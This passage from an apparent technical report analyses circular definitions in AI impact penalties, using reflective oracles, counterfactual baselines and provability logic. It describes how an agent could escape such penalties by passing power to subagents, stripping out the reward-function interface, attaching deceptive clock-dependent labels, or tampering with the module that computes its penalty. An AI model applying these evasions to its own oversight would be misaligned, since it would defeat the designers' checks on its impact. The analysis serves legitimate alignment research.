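Without continuity, there may be no fixed point. Suppose the designer ignores any D up to 0.1 and applies a flat penalty of 5 to anything larger. In Case B, the agent should then press at once if v is at most 0.1 and never press if v is higher. But v is 1 if the agent presses at once and 0 if it never presses, so no stationary policy, random or deterministic, is a fixed point. Dividing D by a scale such as Q^π(s,∅) can cause a similar problem, because the scale may be zero under the agent's own behaviour.

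In Case A, letting the agent randomise adds a third solution to the existing two. If the agent presses with probability 4/9, v is 8/9, D is 0.2, and the penalty of 1 exactly cancels the reward. This fixed point is unstable. If the designer computes D from a slightly higher probability, the agent should press at once, and if the probability is slightly lower, it should never press.

### Programs that ask about themselves

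So far, someone outside the agent has solved the equation for v. An agent that calculates its own penalty has to predict the behaviour of a program that contains the same prediction. If it tries to predict this by running a copy of itself, the copy runs another copy, and the calculation never ends.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives a general solution for programs that reason about one another. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute. The oracle in this paper takes a program M and a probability p. It answers 1 if the probability that M returns 1 is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. M may consult the same oracle, including about M's own output.

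The oracle avoids the paradox because it can answer at random. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program will return 1 with a probability above 0.5, then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 half the time and 0 half the time, the program returns 1 with probability 0.5, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random. A proof that such an oracle exists for all programs at once uses a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem for infinitely many dimensions. Each point in the proof is a pair of tables, one of the oracle's answers and one of the programs' outputs, and a fixed point is a pair whose tables agree with each other.

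An agent chooses between two actions by asking about a program that returns 1 more than half the time exactly when action 1 is better. Fallenstein and colleagues do not discuss impact penalties, but their construction fits the button. In Case B, pressing is worthwhile when v is below 0.2. Let a program E imagine that the agent has waited, and simulate what it does next. To represent the discount, the simulation stops with a probability of 10% after each step without a press. If the simulated agent presses before that, E returns 1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise with probability 0.6. Overall, E returns 1 with probability

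0.6 − 0.5v

which is above one half exactly when v is below 0.2. The agent, real or simulated, presses whenever the oracle answers 1 to the question about E and one half.

If the oracle always answered 1, v would be 1 and the answer would be wrong. It would also be wrong if it always answered 0, because v would then be 0. The only correct oracle answers 1 with probability 1/41, which makes E return 1 exactly half the time. The agent doesn't need a random-number generator, because the oracle's answers are already random.

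No ordinary program can serve as a reflective oracle for all programs. But in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, though nobody can tell at any point how close the latest guess is.

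Wyeth and colleagues also apply the oracle to Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain of its own policy. It estimates the return of each action by assuming it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts, instead of planning ahead. An own-behaviour baseline needs the same kind of estimate for R. Earlier work on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's actual policy was among those its self-model included, and they construct a class of policies that meets this condition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves a related existence result for a predictor whose hypotheses can query an oracle about the predictor itself.

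### Choosing among fixed points

A reflective oracle guarantees a consistent answer but does not determine which one. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game (a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone) corresponds to some reflective oracle. By the same reasoning, Case A has three oracles that answer every question about the agent correctly. Under one the agent always presses, under another it never presses, and under the third it presses with probability 4/9.

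The other repairs disagree about Case A as well:

| Repair | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Known last step | Never press | Press with 0, 18, 35, 52 … steps left |
| Levels, starting from an agent without a penalty | Press at once | Alternates |
| Levels, starting from an idle agent | Never press | Alternates |
| Random stationary policy | Never press, press with probability 4/9, or press at once | Press with probability 1/41 |

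Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on cooperation between AI systems, explained on the podcast AXRP (2023) that designers cannot leave such a choice open, because they have to choose a particular learning scheme and the scheme affects which equilibrium results. Someone who uses game theory to describe people, by contrast, can say that they will reach one equilibrium or another.

One candidate rule is to take the fixed point that is best for the agents. The forum post *cooperative oracles introduction*, which presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, develops this idea for reflective oracles. It proposes an oracle that selects a Pareto-optimal fixed point, meaning that no other fixed point makes one player better off without making another worse off. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player matches the other's probability of cooperating. Every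 shared probability from 0 to 1 is a fixed point, and the proposed oracle selects full cooperation.

If the rule applied to all possible programs, it would exclude nothing, because for every program with some goal there is another with the opposite goal. The post therefore counts only the programs on which a computation depends. For example, it doesn't count a third party who would like both prisoners to defect, because neither prisoner's program refers to that party. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure that finds a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in games with any finite number of players and moves.

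In Case A, this rule selects pressing the button at once, which earns 0.5, while the other fixed points earn 0. A designer probably should not want this. The designer added the penalty out of concern about effects that the task reward leaves out, but the rule ranks the fixed points by the agent's penalised return. Unless the agent's program refers to the designer's wishes, the designer is in the position of the third party in the prisoner's dilemma. A cautious designer might prefer the idle fixed point, but a general preference for idleness would often make the agent useless.

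The penalty and the agent must use the same fixed point, whichever is chosen. Suppose the software that computes D uses the idle fixed point in Case A, while the agent's planner uses the one in which the agent presses at once. The agent then presses, expecting a penalty of 0.5, and receives one of 5. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a common oracle critical, and find it hard to justify for separate players but sensible for an agent that models itself. An agent and its penalty are closer to the self-modelling agent if the designer builds them together.

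### Gurkenglas's demand

Ordering in time is the repair here that best fits the "non-circular implementation" Gurkenglas wanted from Armstrong, because a program that works backwards from the last step uses only answers it has already calculated. Levels also avoid the circle, but only by changing whose behaviour is the baseline. Kakutani's theorem and reflective oracles show that a circular definition has a solution, but the definition remains circular.

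In the comments on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong eventually gives a reply that relies on order in time. If a subagent reacts only to the agent's past movements, backward induction can treat it the same way as a door or a conveyor belt.

This stops working if the subagent reacts to whether a move was optimal. In the paradoxical variation of the gridworld, the subagent presses the red button only on the third turn, after the move it judges, and the episode can end after eight turns. But to find the best first move, the designer must know what the subagent will do on the third turn, and that depends on which first move was best.

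The same trouble can arise when a machine knows the agent's policy and so does not have to wait for the agent's moves. Armstrong's *(In)action rollouts* leaves open whether a subagent knows from the start what the agent will do after the rollout, or sees only the moves so far. If it sees only the moves, its behaviour is a function of the past. If it knows the whole policy, its behaviour at or after a given step may depend on what the policy prescribes for that step, regardless of what the agent actually does. The designer then has to solve for the policy and the subagent's behaviour together.

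Chance can still remove the circle. The subagent can consult a reflective oracle about which first move is better and treat the answer as correct. If the oracle names walking with a probability of about 0.53 and waiting otherwise, both moves have an expected auxiliary return of 0.57, so the oracle may answer at random. V*, which was undefined in this world, is then 0.57. For a finite set of questions that refer only to one another, with a limit on the number of consultations, Fallenstein and colleagues show how to find the probabilities by solving an ordinary game. The designer could therefore calculate the 0.53 beforehand and give the subagent a random-number generator.

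But this subagent does not follow its instruction exactly. Both first moves are now optimal, so it should always stay idle, yet it presses the red button about half the time. The oracle cannot prevent this, because its answers never reveal an exact tie.

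## Counterfactual formulations

With ordering or chance, the designer looks for a consistent answer to the question of what the real agent would do. The designer could also suppose a specific change to the agent or its circumstances, work out what would follow, and use the result as the baseline for the impact penalty. This avoids circularity if the supposed behaviour doesn't depend on the decision the agent is making now. For example, to judge how much a cook adds to a restaurant, the owner might imagine a day when the cook is ill. The owner can do this without knowing what the cook will decide to make for dinner, because the illness doesn't depend on that decision.

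| Supposition | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The agent's action at this step | The agent's program, and everything the action does not cause |
| Reward replacement | The reward function inside the agent | The agent's way of planning, its body and the world |
| Start signal | Whether the agent was ever switched on | Everything independent of the signal |
| Label | The policy or reward named on an action | The physical movement |

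*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses a start signal, and Gurkenglas suggested labels in the comments on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. Neither source covers the one-use button or the lever machine, so the calculations for those two are constructed examples.

In Case B, the penalty for pressing is 5v, where v is the auxiliary value of the state after waiting one step. Neither always pressing nor never pressing is a fixed point. The lever machine gives a reward of 1 for whichever lever is not R-optimal.

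### Overriding the action

A causal intervention sets one variable by force and lets only its effects change. Intervening to make the agent do ∅ now overrides its action for one step but leaves its program unchanged, so the agent chooses its actions as usual from the next step on.

The own-behaviour penalty already contains this supposition, because Q^π(s,∅) is the auxiliary return if the agent has to wait once and then follows π. In Case B, the override takes the present decision out of the calculation, but the agent faces the same decision under the same penalty one step later, so the circularity is only postponed. Backward induction works when the episode has a known last step, because postponing the circularity eventually removes it, but in an endless episode it can be postponed forever.

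A longer override makes the definition less circular. Suppose the baseline holds the agent still for n further steps after the wait. If the agent would press as soon as it was free, v is 0.9^n. With n at 15, the penalty is 1.03 and the agent should not press. With n at 16, the penalty is 0.93, so pressing earns 0.07 and pressing at once is a fixed point. Never pressing is not a fixed point, because v would be 0 and the press would carry no penalty. The definition now has exactly one deterministic stationary solution, but only because discounting has reduced the value of the agent's later press to less than a fifth. If the override lasts forever, the baseline is inaction, v is 0, and the agent presses without penalty.

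The override does nothing for the lever machine, because it settles only which lever moves and not which lever is optimal.

Designers might estimate these returns by actually overriding the agent occasionally and recording how much R follows. Langlois and Everitt, in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse agents whose executed action can differ from the one their policy chose. Some common learning algorithms ignore the modifications, while others respond to them. If the algorithm responds to them, the overrides would change the policy, and the designers would be recording the behaviour of an agent that has learned to expect overrides.

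### Replacing the reward

The real agent maximises R0 − ωD, so the designer has to decide how much of this objective to remove in the counterfactual. If R replaces the whole expression, the altered agent is the hypothetical maximiser. In Case B it presses at once, v is 1, the penalty is 5, and the real agent never presses. If the designer removes only the penalty, the altered agent is the level-1 agent of the previous section. It also presses at once, and the result is the same. Both versions avoid the circularity because the altered agent has no penalty.

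The circularity returns if the designer replaces R0 with R but keeps the penalty, which is one way to read Gurkenglas's suggestion to subtract ωD from every R. Pressing the button yields as much R as R0, so the altered agent faces the same problem as the real agent. If D counts the auxiliary reward that the altered agent would collect, that agent has a reason to wait if it presses and a reason to press if it waits for ever, so the contradiction now arises for the altered agent instead of the real one.

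D could instead count what the altered agent has left after its own penalties. The value of the unpressed button is then the better of pressing and waiting:

v = max(1 − 5v, 0.9v)

The only solution is v = 1/6. Pressing leaves the altered agent 1 − 5/6 = 1/6, and waiting is worth 0.15, so it presses. A solution exists because the return after penalties falls gradually as the penalty rises, whereas the collected reward jumps between 1 and 0. But the real agent now also has a penalty of 5/6, so it presses too and keeps 1/6. For any weight ω, pressing leaves 1/(1 + ω), which is always above zero, so the designer cannot stop the press by raising ω. When the same proposal used Q-values, the imagined agent never pressed and the penalty was 5.

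Reward replacement also fails with the lever machine, because an agent that maximises R would have to pull the R-optimal lever, and there is none.

### The interface objection

A commenter on Turner's post *Towards a New Impact Measure* objected that an agent can make reward replacement useless. To find out how much R the agent could obtain, the designers in effect replace its reward function with R in a world that the agent has already changed. The commenter asked what would stop the agent from undermining this replacement, for example by first passing its power to a subagent. The agent's reward function would then control very little, and replacing it with R would make little difference to what happens.

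Turner answered that his penalty requires no surgery, and pointed to its formula. The commenter replied that the Q-values in the formula are still answers to the surgical question, even if the agent learns them. Changing the reward function would alter the future only because the agent had not yet redesigned itself to remove the interface, which it would do under optimisation pressure. The commenter also adapted the trick to Turner's comparison with ∅. In this version, the subagent would give the agent as much R after a switch as the agent could have obtained alone, much as in Armstrong's gridworld.

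Turner's second reply was that his new proposal uses the task reward in place of R, so there is nothing to insert. He conceded that the agent might build a device that checks whether it is running its inaction policy, but he still had the intuition that some equation would produce the right behaviour. He compared the problem to the easy part of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its reward signal. Designers can patch such an agent repeatedly, but the real fix is to have it judge future consequences by its current utility function.

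This reply reduces the surgery but doesn't eliminate it. V* for R0 is the return of an agent that pursues R0 alone, while the real agent pursues R0 minus a penalty, so the designer still has to imagine removing the penalty. The comparison with wireheading doesn't quite fit either. If an agent cares about the world, a false reward signal does nothing to further its current goal. But here the penalty is part of the current goal, so an agent that judges plans by that goal will favour plans that keep the penalty at zero.

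Turner's post contains a possible defence, which he calls intent verification. On a utility scale of 0 to 1, the test adds a penalty of 1.01 to any action that does not make the task more attainable than doing nothing would. Turner expected this to exclude even a self-improvement that works only while the agent pursues its penalised goal. An instruction telling a subagent when to hold back contributes nothing to the task, so the agent could not add it as a separate action. But if writing the whole program counts as one action, the program's useful parts could let it pass the test with the instruction included. Turner saw this difficulty with coarse actions and suggested allowing only the best or nearly the best actions for the task.

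Armstrong and Levinstein describe a related weakness in their own scheme. Their AI calculates its penalty with its own probability module. If the penalty refers to the module as "that box over there", the AI can physically alter the box. They are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions kept the commitment.

### A signal that may not arrive

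In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, the signal that turns on the AI runs along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The penalty measures how much the probable future given that the signal arrives (X) differs from the probable future given that it doesn't (¬X).

The gas is there because a probability conditional on ¬X is undefined if ¬X cannot happen. An agent that conditions on its own actions has the same problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that if the agent knows it will not take an action, calculating that action's expected utility means dividing by zero. The gas keeps the probability of ¬X above zero, and its behaviour doesn't depend on what the AI decides.

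Almost every physical detail of the world differs depending on whether the AI is running, because even a small difference spreads. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and so tips a close election. They don't want to count this as a high impact, since many other small events could also have tipped the election. They therefore compare what one could predict in advance in each case. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box, so that nobody outside can see whether it is running and react to that.

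One of their measures takes a large set of utility functions and checks how much knowing X changes the expected value of each. With R as the only function, and leaving out the other background facts that they include, the penalty is based on

D = |E(R given X) − E(R given ¬X)|

The expectation given X covers what the AI will actually do, as V^π does, while the expectation given ¬X covers a world without the AI. In Case B, with one penalty for the whole episode, nobody presses the button if the signal fails, so pressing at once gives D = 1 and a total of −4. Never pressing gives 0, so the agent never presses, and its inaction doesn't reduce the penalty for a press. Conditioning on the event removes the circularity, but it makes inaction the baseline, and the agent's own behaviour is only what is compared with that baseline.

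Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that if the signal failed, people would probably doubt their estimates and try to turn the AI on again. The world given ¬X would then contain the same agent, started later. If the designers restart it one step later, and v is the discounted auxiliary return that its policy produces, counted from its own start, then the baseline is 0.9v. With a weight of 5, any departure from the baseline loses five times what it could gain, so the agent does best to match the baseline. But the restarted agent follows the same policy, so v has to equal 0.9v, which is possible only if v is 0. The baseline again depends on the agent's own policy, and the only solution is that the agent never presses. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest preventing the AI from taking such later attempts into account.

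Conditioning on ¬X also brings in whatever ¬X is evidence for. If the gas blocked signals mainly during thunderstorms, the comparison world would be stormier than the real one, and the penalty would include the difference. Armstrong and Levinstein note that a counterfactual supposition might be better for someone interested only in causal consequences, but they use conditional probability for simplicity. Giving the alternative a small probability makes the counterfactual well defined, but it may still not be sensible. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent is confident that it will take the left path, and could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to come with insanity and other bad consequences, so it always goes left.

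Another difficulty arises if the agent can observe the event. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two AIs, Alice and Bob, that each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each has a low-impact goal that applies only to worlds in which the other is off. Alice regards her coordinate as harmless because the laser would miss without Bob's. Together they deflect the asteroid. But if Alice and Bob are robots that can meet, each has to act as though the other were off while seeing that it is on, and their behaviour becomes undefined.

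For the lever machine, the event resolves only the side of the comparison where nobody pulls a lever, and the payment is still as contradictory as before when the agent is on.

### Reading the agent's mind

The subagent in Armstrong's gridworld needs a way to tell whether the agent is pursuing R. Armstrong suggested that the agent could let the subagent read its mind. Gurkenglas objected that mind-reading violates the Cartesian assumption, so nobody can reason about it formally yet. Under the Cartesian assumption, agent and environment interact only through actions and observations. Impact penalties rely on this assumption because Q(s,a) gives a single return for each state and action, regardless of what happened inside the agent before it acted.

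*Embedded Agency* illustrates the assumption with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, so Alexei can consider every input and pick the one with the best result. He is not in the game, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she acts on. Her choice is a fact about that world, and since she will take only one action, it isn't clear what it means for that action to be better than the others. The world may also contain copies of her, so there is no clear boundary where her actions go out and observations come in.

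The agent would be in Emmy's position if a new lever machine inspected its program and gave a reward of 1 only for pulling the lever that the program does not choose. If the program chooses the left lever, the agent gets 0. If someone then forces its arm to the right, it gets 1, so Q for the right lever is 1. But an agent whose program chose the right lever would get 0 for pulling it. The penalty would therefore use a return that no deterministic program can earn by its own choice.

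Armstrong answered that mind-reading is unnecessary because the agent's visible movements can signal that it is pursuing R. He is right in the gridworld, where anyone can see the robot walking towards the red button. Movements are a poorer signal when a single movement serves several goals. Pressing the one-use button earns both R0 and R, so an observer can't tell from the press which of them the agent wants.

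Since 2020 there has been some progress on what Gurkenglas said was not "yet" possible. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study Newcomblike environments, which respond to the agent's policy, and in these one can at least prove which policies an agent could settle on. Their theory does not cover an environment that can rewrite the agent as well as predict it.

### Labelled actions

Gurkenglas suggested that Armstrong could get what he wanted without mind-reading if each action were annotated with the policy the agent is following or the reward it is maximising, adding that "lying is illegal". The label is part of the action, so a subagent can respond to it without looking inside the agent. Armstrong's instruction to do nothing until the agent stops optimising R then becomes to do nothing until an action is labelled with something other than R. Checking a label doesn't require knowing which move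 is optimal, so the instruction is no longer circular.

Labels can also give the lever machine a consistent rule. Suppose it gives a reward of 0 for any pull with the label R and 1 for a pull with any other label. An honest agent that pursues R gets 0 from either lever, so the levers are equally good and there is no contradiction. This requires the ban on lying, because the agent would get 1 by attaching a false label. If an honest label only has to name the reward in the agent's program, someone can check it by reading the program, but the labels were meant to make that unnecessary. If a label is honest only when the action is the best one for R, the machine's output again depends on which action is optimal, and the paradox can recur.

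In Case B, if the label gives the agent's goal as "R0 alone", the agent would press after waiting, so the penalty is 5. If the label gives it as "R0 − ωD", the definition is still circular, because we can't tell what an agent with that goal would do until we know D.

The label can also specify a complete policy, which the agent then has to follow. If it has to choose between "always press" and "never press", the first earns −4 and the second 0. An honest agent chooses "never press" and may not press afterwards, even though pressing would incur no penalty. The contradiction disappears because the rule against lying forbids the deviation that caused it. But if the label may refer to the clock, the agent can write "press now, and if the button is somehow still unpressed, never press it". After a wait, an agent bound by this label would leave the button alone, so v is 0, the penalty is 0, and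 the press earns the full reward of 1. The agent never has to keep its promise not to press later, because it has already pressed the button.

Gurkenglas expected labels to also constrain the agent in the gridworld, since the agent would have to keep following the rollout policy π0 to preserve its ability to obtain R. This argument assumed that the comparison action also comes from π0. Armstrong replied that the standard penalty uses ∅ as the comparison action, and that the subagent can escape all restrictions when the comparison and the rollout use different policies.

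In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong also uses a kind of label, but as a loophole. He imagines the agent adding information to an action without affecting the outside world, such as a note that it is not following the policy assumed in the penalty. If that is impossible, a variant of ∅ with a very small impact would do as a signal. From either one, the subagent can learn that it is not in the course of events from which the designers calculate the penalty, which leaves it almost free of restrictions. The sooner it learns this, the easier its job is, because until then it has to stay ready to satisfy the penalty for many different auxiliary rewards.

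## Modal formulations

Gurkenglas suggested modal logic as a way out of the circularity in the comments on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, but never explained how it would help. The application to impact penalties below is therefore this report's own, and it uses results that logicians and decision theorists proved for other purposes.

Modal logic adds an operator, □, to ordinary logic. Philosophers often read □ as "necessarily". In provability logic, the version that suits programs, □p means that p is provable in a fixed formal system, which here is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The designer can then replace the question "would the agent press the button?" with "does PA prove that the agent would press the button?" The answers can differ, so the new definition can have a solution where the original had none.

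### Löb's theorem

Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so a statement about either is also a statement about whole numbers. PA can therefore express both "this program presses the button" and "PA proves that this program presses the button". A sentence can even refer to its own code.

This allows provability versions of the two old puzzles about truth. The liar becomes a sentence p with p ↔ ¬□p, or "I am not provable". Gödel showed that PA does not prove this sentence, which is therefore true. The truth-teller becomes p ↔ □p, or "I am provable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Leon Henkin asked about such sentences in 1952, and Löb answered him three years later. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p. The sentence "I am provable" is therefore provable and true.

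Under the theorem, PA can prove □p → p only for sentences p that it also proves. This is surprising because □p → p means only that if PA proves p, then p is true, and that holds for every sentence p about the whole numbers.

The proof needs three facts about PA. If PA proves A, it also proves □A. It proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), and it proves □A → □□A. Now suppose that PA proves □p → p, and take a sentence q that refers to itself so that q ↔ (□q → p). PA can then reason as follows:

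□q → □(□q → p), because q implies □q → p

□q → (□□q → □p)

□q → □p, because □q already gives □□q

□q → p, because □p gives p

The last line is equivalent to q, so PA proves q. It therefore also proves □q, and p follows from □q and the last line.

### Agents that act on proofs

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses Löb's theorem to design programs that can read each other's source code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two programs that simulate each other before choosing fall into the same endless regress as an agent that simulates itself. Earlier researchers had looked for fixed points of strategies that respond to each other, but the paper notes that there are often several of these or none. The own-behaviour penalty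 has the same problem.

Their program FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Let a mean that one of them cooperates and b that the other does. Then a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a, so PA proves □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b), where ∧ means "and". By Löb's theorem, PA proves a ∧ b, and both cooperate. The outcome is cooperation rather than defection because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. If we reverse the rule, so that each program defects only if PA proves that the other defects, the same argument shows that both defect.

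Older programs cooperated by checking whether the opponent's code was identical to their own. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that an irrelevant comment in the code is enough to end this cooperation. FairBots cooperate even if different programmers wrote them in different languages. FairBot is what Barasz and colleagues call a modal agent, whose action depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent behaves towards it and towards simpler agents. The appendix of *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the proof for FairBot and states that the proof also requires the formal system to prove only true statements.

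Another of their programs, PrudentBot, uses two formal systems. To exploit opponents that cooperate with everyone, it cooperates only if it also finds a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PA cannot prove this about FairBot, because FairBot defects against that program only because PA does not prove a falsehood, and PA cannot prove that about itself. PrudentBot therefore searches for this proof in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

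### Why there is exactly one solution

Two FairBots have a unique outcome because each refers to the other's behaviour only inside □. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the general result in 1975. Suppose A(p) is a formula in which every p stands inside some □. Then there is a sentence B, which does not contain p, such that

B ↔ A(B)

is provable, and any other sentence with this property is provably equivalent to B. In other words, the equation p ↔ A(p) has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. Boolos (1993), in *The fixed point theorem*, calls this "the most striking application of modal logic" to the concept of provability. The theorem does not cover the original liar, p ↔ ¬p, or the original truth-teller, p ↔ p, because in these p stands outside any □.

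The theorem holds in the system GL, named after Gödel and Löb. GL adds Löb's theorem, □(□p → p) → □p, as an axiom to the usual rules for □. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures everything PA can prove about its own provability in this simple language.

The solutions are easy to find on a chain of imaginary worlds, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. □A is true at a world if A is true at every lower world. World 0 has no lower worlds, so □A is true there for every A, including the contradiction ⊥. In other words, PA "proves" everything at world 0, as an inconsistent system does. At world 1, □⊥ is false but □□⊥ is true, whereas both are false in actual arithmetic.

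A weaker false statement of this kind holds at each higher world. A sentence built only from ⊥, □ and the ordinary connectives eventually settles on one truth value as we go up the chain, and that is its real truth value. PA proves the sentence only if it is true at every world, including the lowest ones.

The chain also shows why the solution is unique. If p appears only inside □, then its value at each world depends only on its values at lower worlds, so we can work out its value at world 0 and then at each world above. Backward induction worked through the steps of an episode in the same way, but it needed a known last step, whereas the chain has a lowest world even if the episode never ends.

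### Four solutions for the one-use button

As before, γ is 0.9, ω is 5, and a press ends the episode. Let p mean that the agent presses the button whenever the button is unpressed, and assume that the agent never presses it if p is false. The auxiliary value v after waiting is 1 if p is true and 0 if it is false. The designer calculates v by looking for a proof, and needs a default in case there isn't one. Under the idle default, the designer assumes that p is false unless PA proves that it is true. Under the pressing default, the designer assumes that p is true unless PA proves that it is false.

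In Case A, which counts the auxiliary reward for the press itself, pressing is worthwhile only for an agent that would have pressed anyway. Under the idle default, a proof of p gives v = 1, and pressing earns 0.5. Without a proof v is 0, and pressing earns −4. The agent therefore presses exactly if PA proves that it does:

p ↔ □p

At world 0, □p is true because there are no lower worlds, so p is true. At world 1, p is true at the only lower world, so □p and p are true again, and the same holds at every higher world. PA therefore proves p, the agent presses, and the designer's assumption is correct.

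Under the pressing default, a proof of ¬p gives v = 0 and makes pressing unattractive, while without one v is 1 and pressing earns 0.5. Now the agent refrains exactly if PA proves that it refrains:

¬p ↔ □¬p

At world 0, □¬p is true, so p is false. At world 1, p is false at the only lower world, so □¬p is again true and p is false. The same reasoning applies at every higher world, so PA proves ¬p. The agent never presses, and the designer's assumption is again correct. Both fixed points of Case A are still available, and the burden of proof determines which one results.

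In Case B, which compares only the next states, pressing is worthwhile only for an agent that would not have pressed. Under the idle default, a proof of p gives a penalty of 5, and without a proof the penalty is 0. The agent presses exactly if PA does not prove that it does:

p ↔ ¬□p

At world 0, □p is true, so p is false. At world 1, □p is false because p is false at world 0, so p is true. Every higher world also has world 0 below it, so p is true there too. The sentence that is false at world 0 and true everywhere else is ¬□⊥, which means that PA is consistent. Since PA is consistent, the agent presses. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the agent presses. The designer finds no proof, assumes v is 0 and sets the penalty at 0. The real v is 1, so the penalty should have been 5.

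Under the pressing default, a proof of ¬p removes the penalty, and the equation is

p ↔ □¬p

At world 0, □¬p is true, so p is true. Every higher world has world 0 below it, where p is true, so □¬p and p are both false there. The solution is therefore p ↔ □⊥. The agent never presses, but PA cannot prove this, so the designer sets the penalty for pressing at 5 because of a later press that does not happen.

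| Case and default | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above | Agent | v assumed | True v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, idle | p | p | p | presses | 1 | 1 |
| A, pressing | ¬p | ¬p | ¬p | never presses | 0 | 0 |
| B, idle | ¬p | p | p | presses | 0 | 1 |
| B, pressing | p | ¬p | ¬p | never presses | 1 | 0 |

In all four rows the agent does the opposite of the default. In Case A it does so because PA proves that the default is wrong. In Case B the default is also wrong, but PA proves nothing about the agent, so the designer never learns that it is wrong.

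### A unique answer that is false

The modal version always produces an answer, but in Case B that answer is false under any default or formal system. If the designer's assumption about v were correct, the agent's behaviour would be a best response to a penalty computed from that same behaviour. That would make it a deterministic stationary fixed point, and Case B has none.

A stronger system only moves the error up the chain. A designer who reasons in PA+1 can see that the agent under the idle default presses, because PA+1 contains the axiom that PA is consistent. But if the penalty itself uses proofs in PA+1, the equation becomes

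p ↔ ¬□(¬□⊥ → p)

and p is now false at worlds 0 and 1 and true from world 2 upwards. The agent still presses. To prove it, one would need the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove.

Raising the weight ω doesn't prevent the press under the idle default in Case B either, because the penalty for pressing is ω × 0. Under the pressing default, any ω above 1 prevents it. A cautious designer would prefer the pressing default because it stops the agent from pressing the button in both cases, though in Case B it does so by penalising something that would not have happened.

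The modal version gives the same behaviour as the original definition whenever the original is not circular. If the episode has a known last step, PA can prove by calculation what the agent does on that step, then on the step before, and so on. Provability in the modal version therefore matches truth in the original, and the agent behaves as backward induction prescribes.

### The levers and the subagent

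The machine that rewards only the lever that is not R-optimal can also be specified consistently. Suppose it pays for the left lever unless PA proves that the left lever is optimal, in which case it pays for the right one. If q means that the left lever is optimal, then q ↔ ¬□q. PA cannot prove q, so the machine pays for the left lever, which is therefore optimal. The machine always pays for the better lever, although its designer wanted it to pay for the worse one.

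Gurkenglas was commenting on the instruction that Armstrong's subagent do nothing until the agent stops optimising R. In Armstrong's gridworld, PA proves that walking to the red button is optimal and that waiting is not, so we can replace "optimal" with "provably optimal" without changing anything.

In the paradoxical variation, the subagent judges the agent's first move and presses the red button on the third turn if that move was not optimal. In a modal version it presses the button unless PA proves that the move was optimal. Let W mean that walking is optimal and T that waiting is. Walking returns 0.43 if PA proves W and 0.73 if it does not. Waiting returns 0.39 if PA proves T and 0.73 if it does not. Comparing these returns gives two equations:

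T ↔ ¬□T

W ↔ (¬□W or □T)

Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* notes that the theorem covers several sentences that refer to each other. Only W is true at world 0, only T is true at world 1, and both are true from world 2 upwards. So both moves are optimal in reality, and PA proves neither fact. The subagent presses the red button after either move, and V*, which was undefined in this world, is 0.73.

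Armstrong's instruction, however, requires the subagent to stay idle after an optimal move. The subagent broke this rule about half the time with a reflective oracle, and it always breaks it in the modal formulation.

### The five-and-ten problem

So far PA has been used only to determine what the agent would do after a wait. A designer might want to use it for the whole comparison, by proving statements of the form "if the agent does this, the return will be that", but this leads to a well-known difficulty.

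In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10, and its payoff is the amount it takes. The agent knows its own source code and searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the 10.

Let S be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". Suppose PA proves S. If the agent searches long enough, it finds the proof and takes the 5. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S, so the agent takes the 5.

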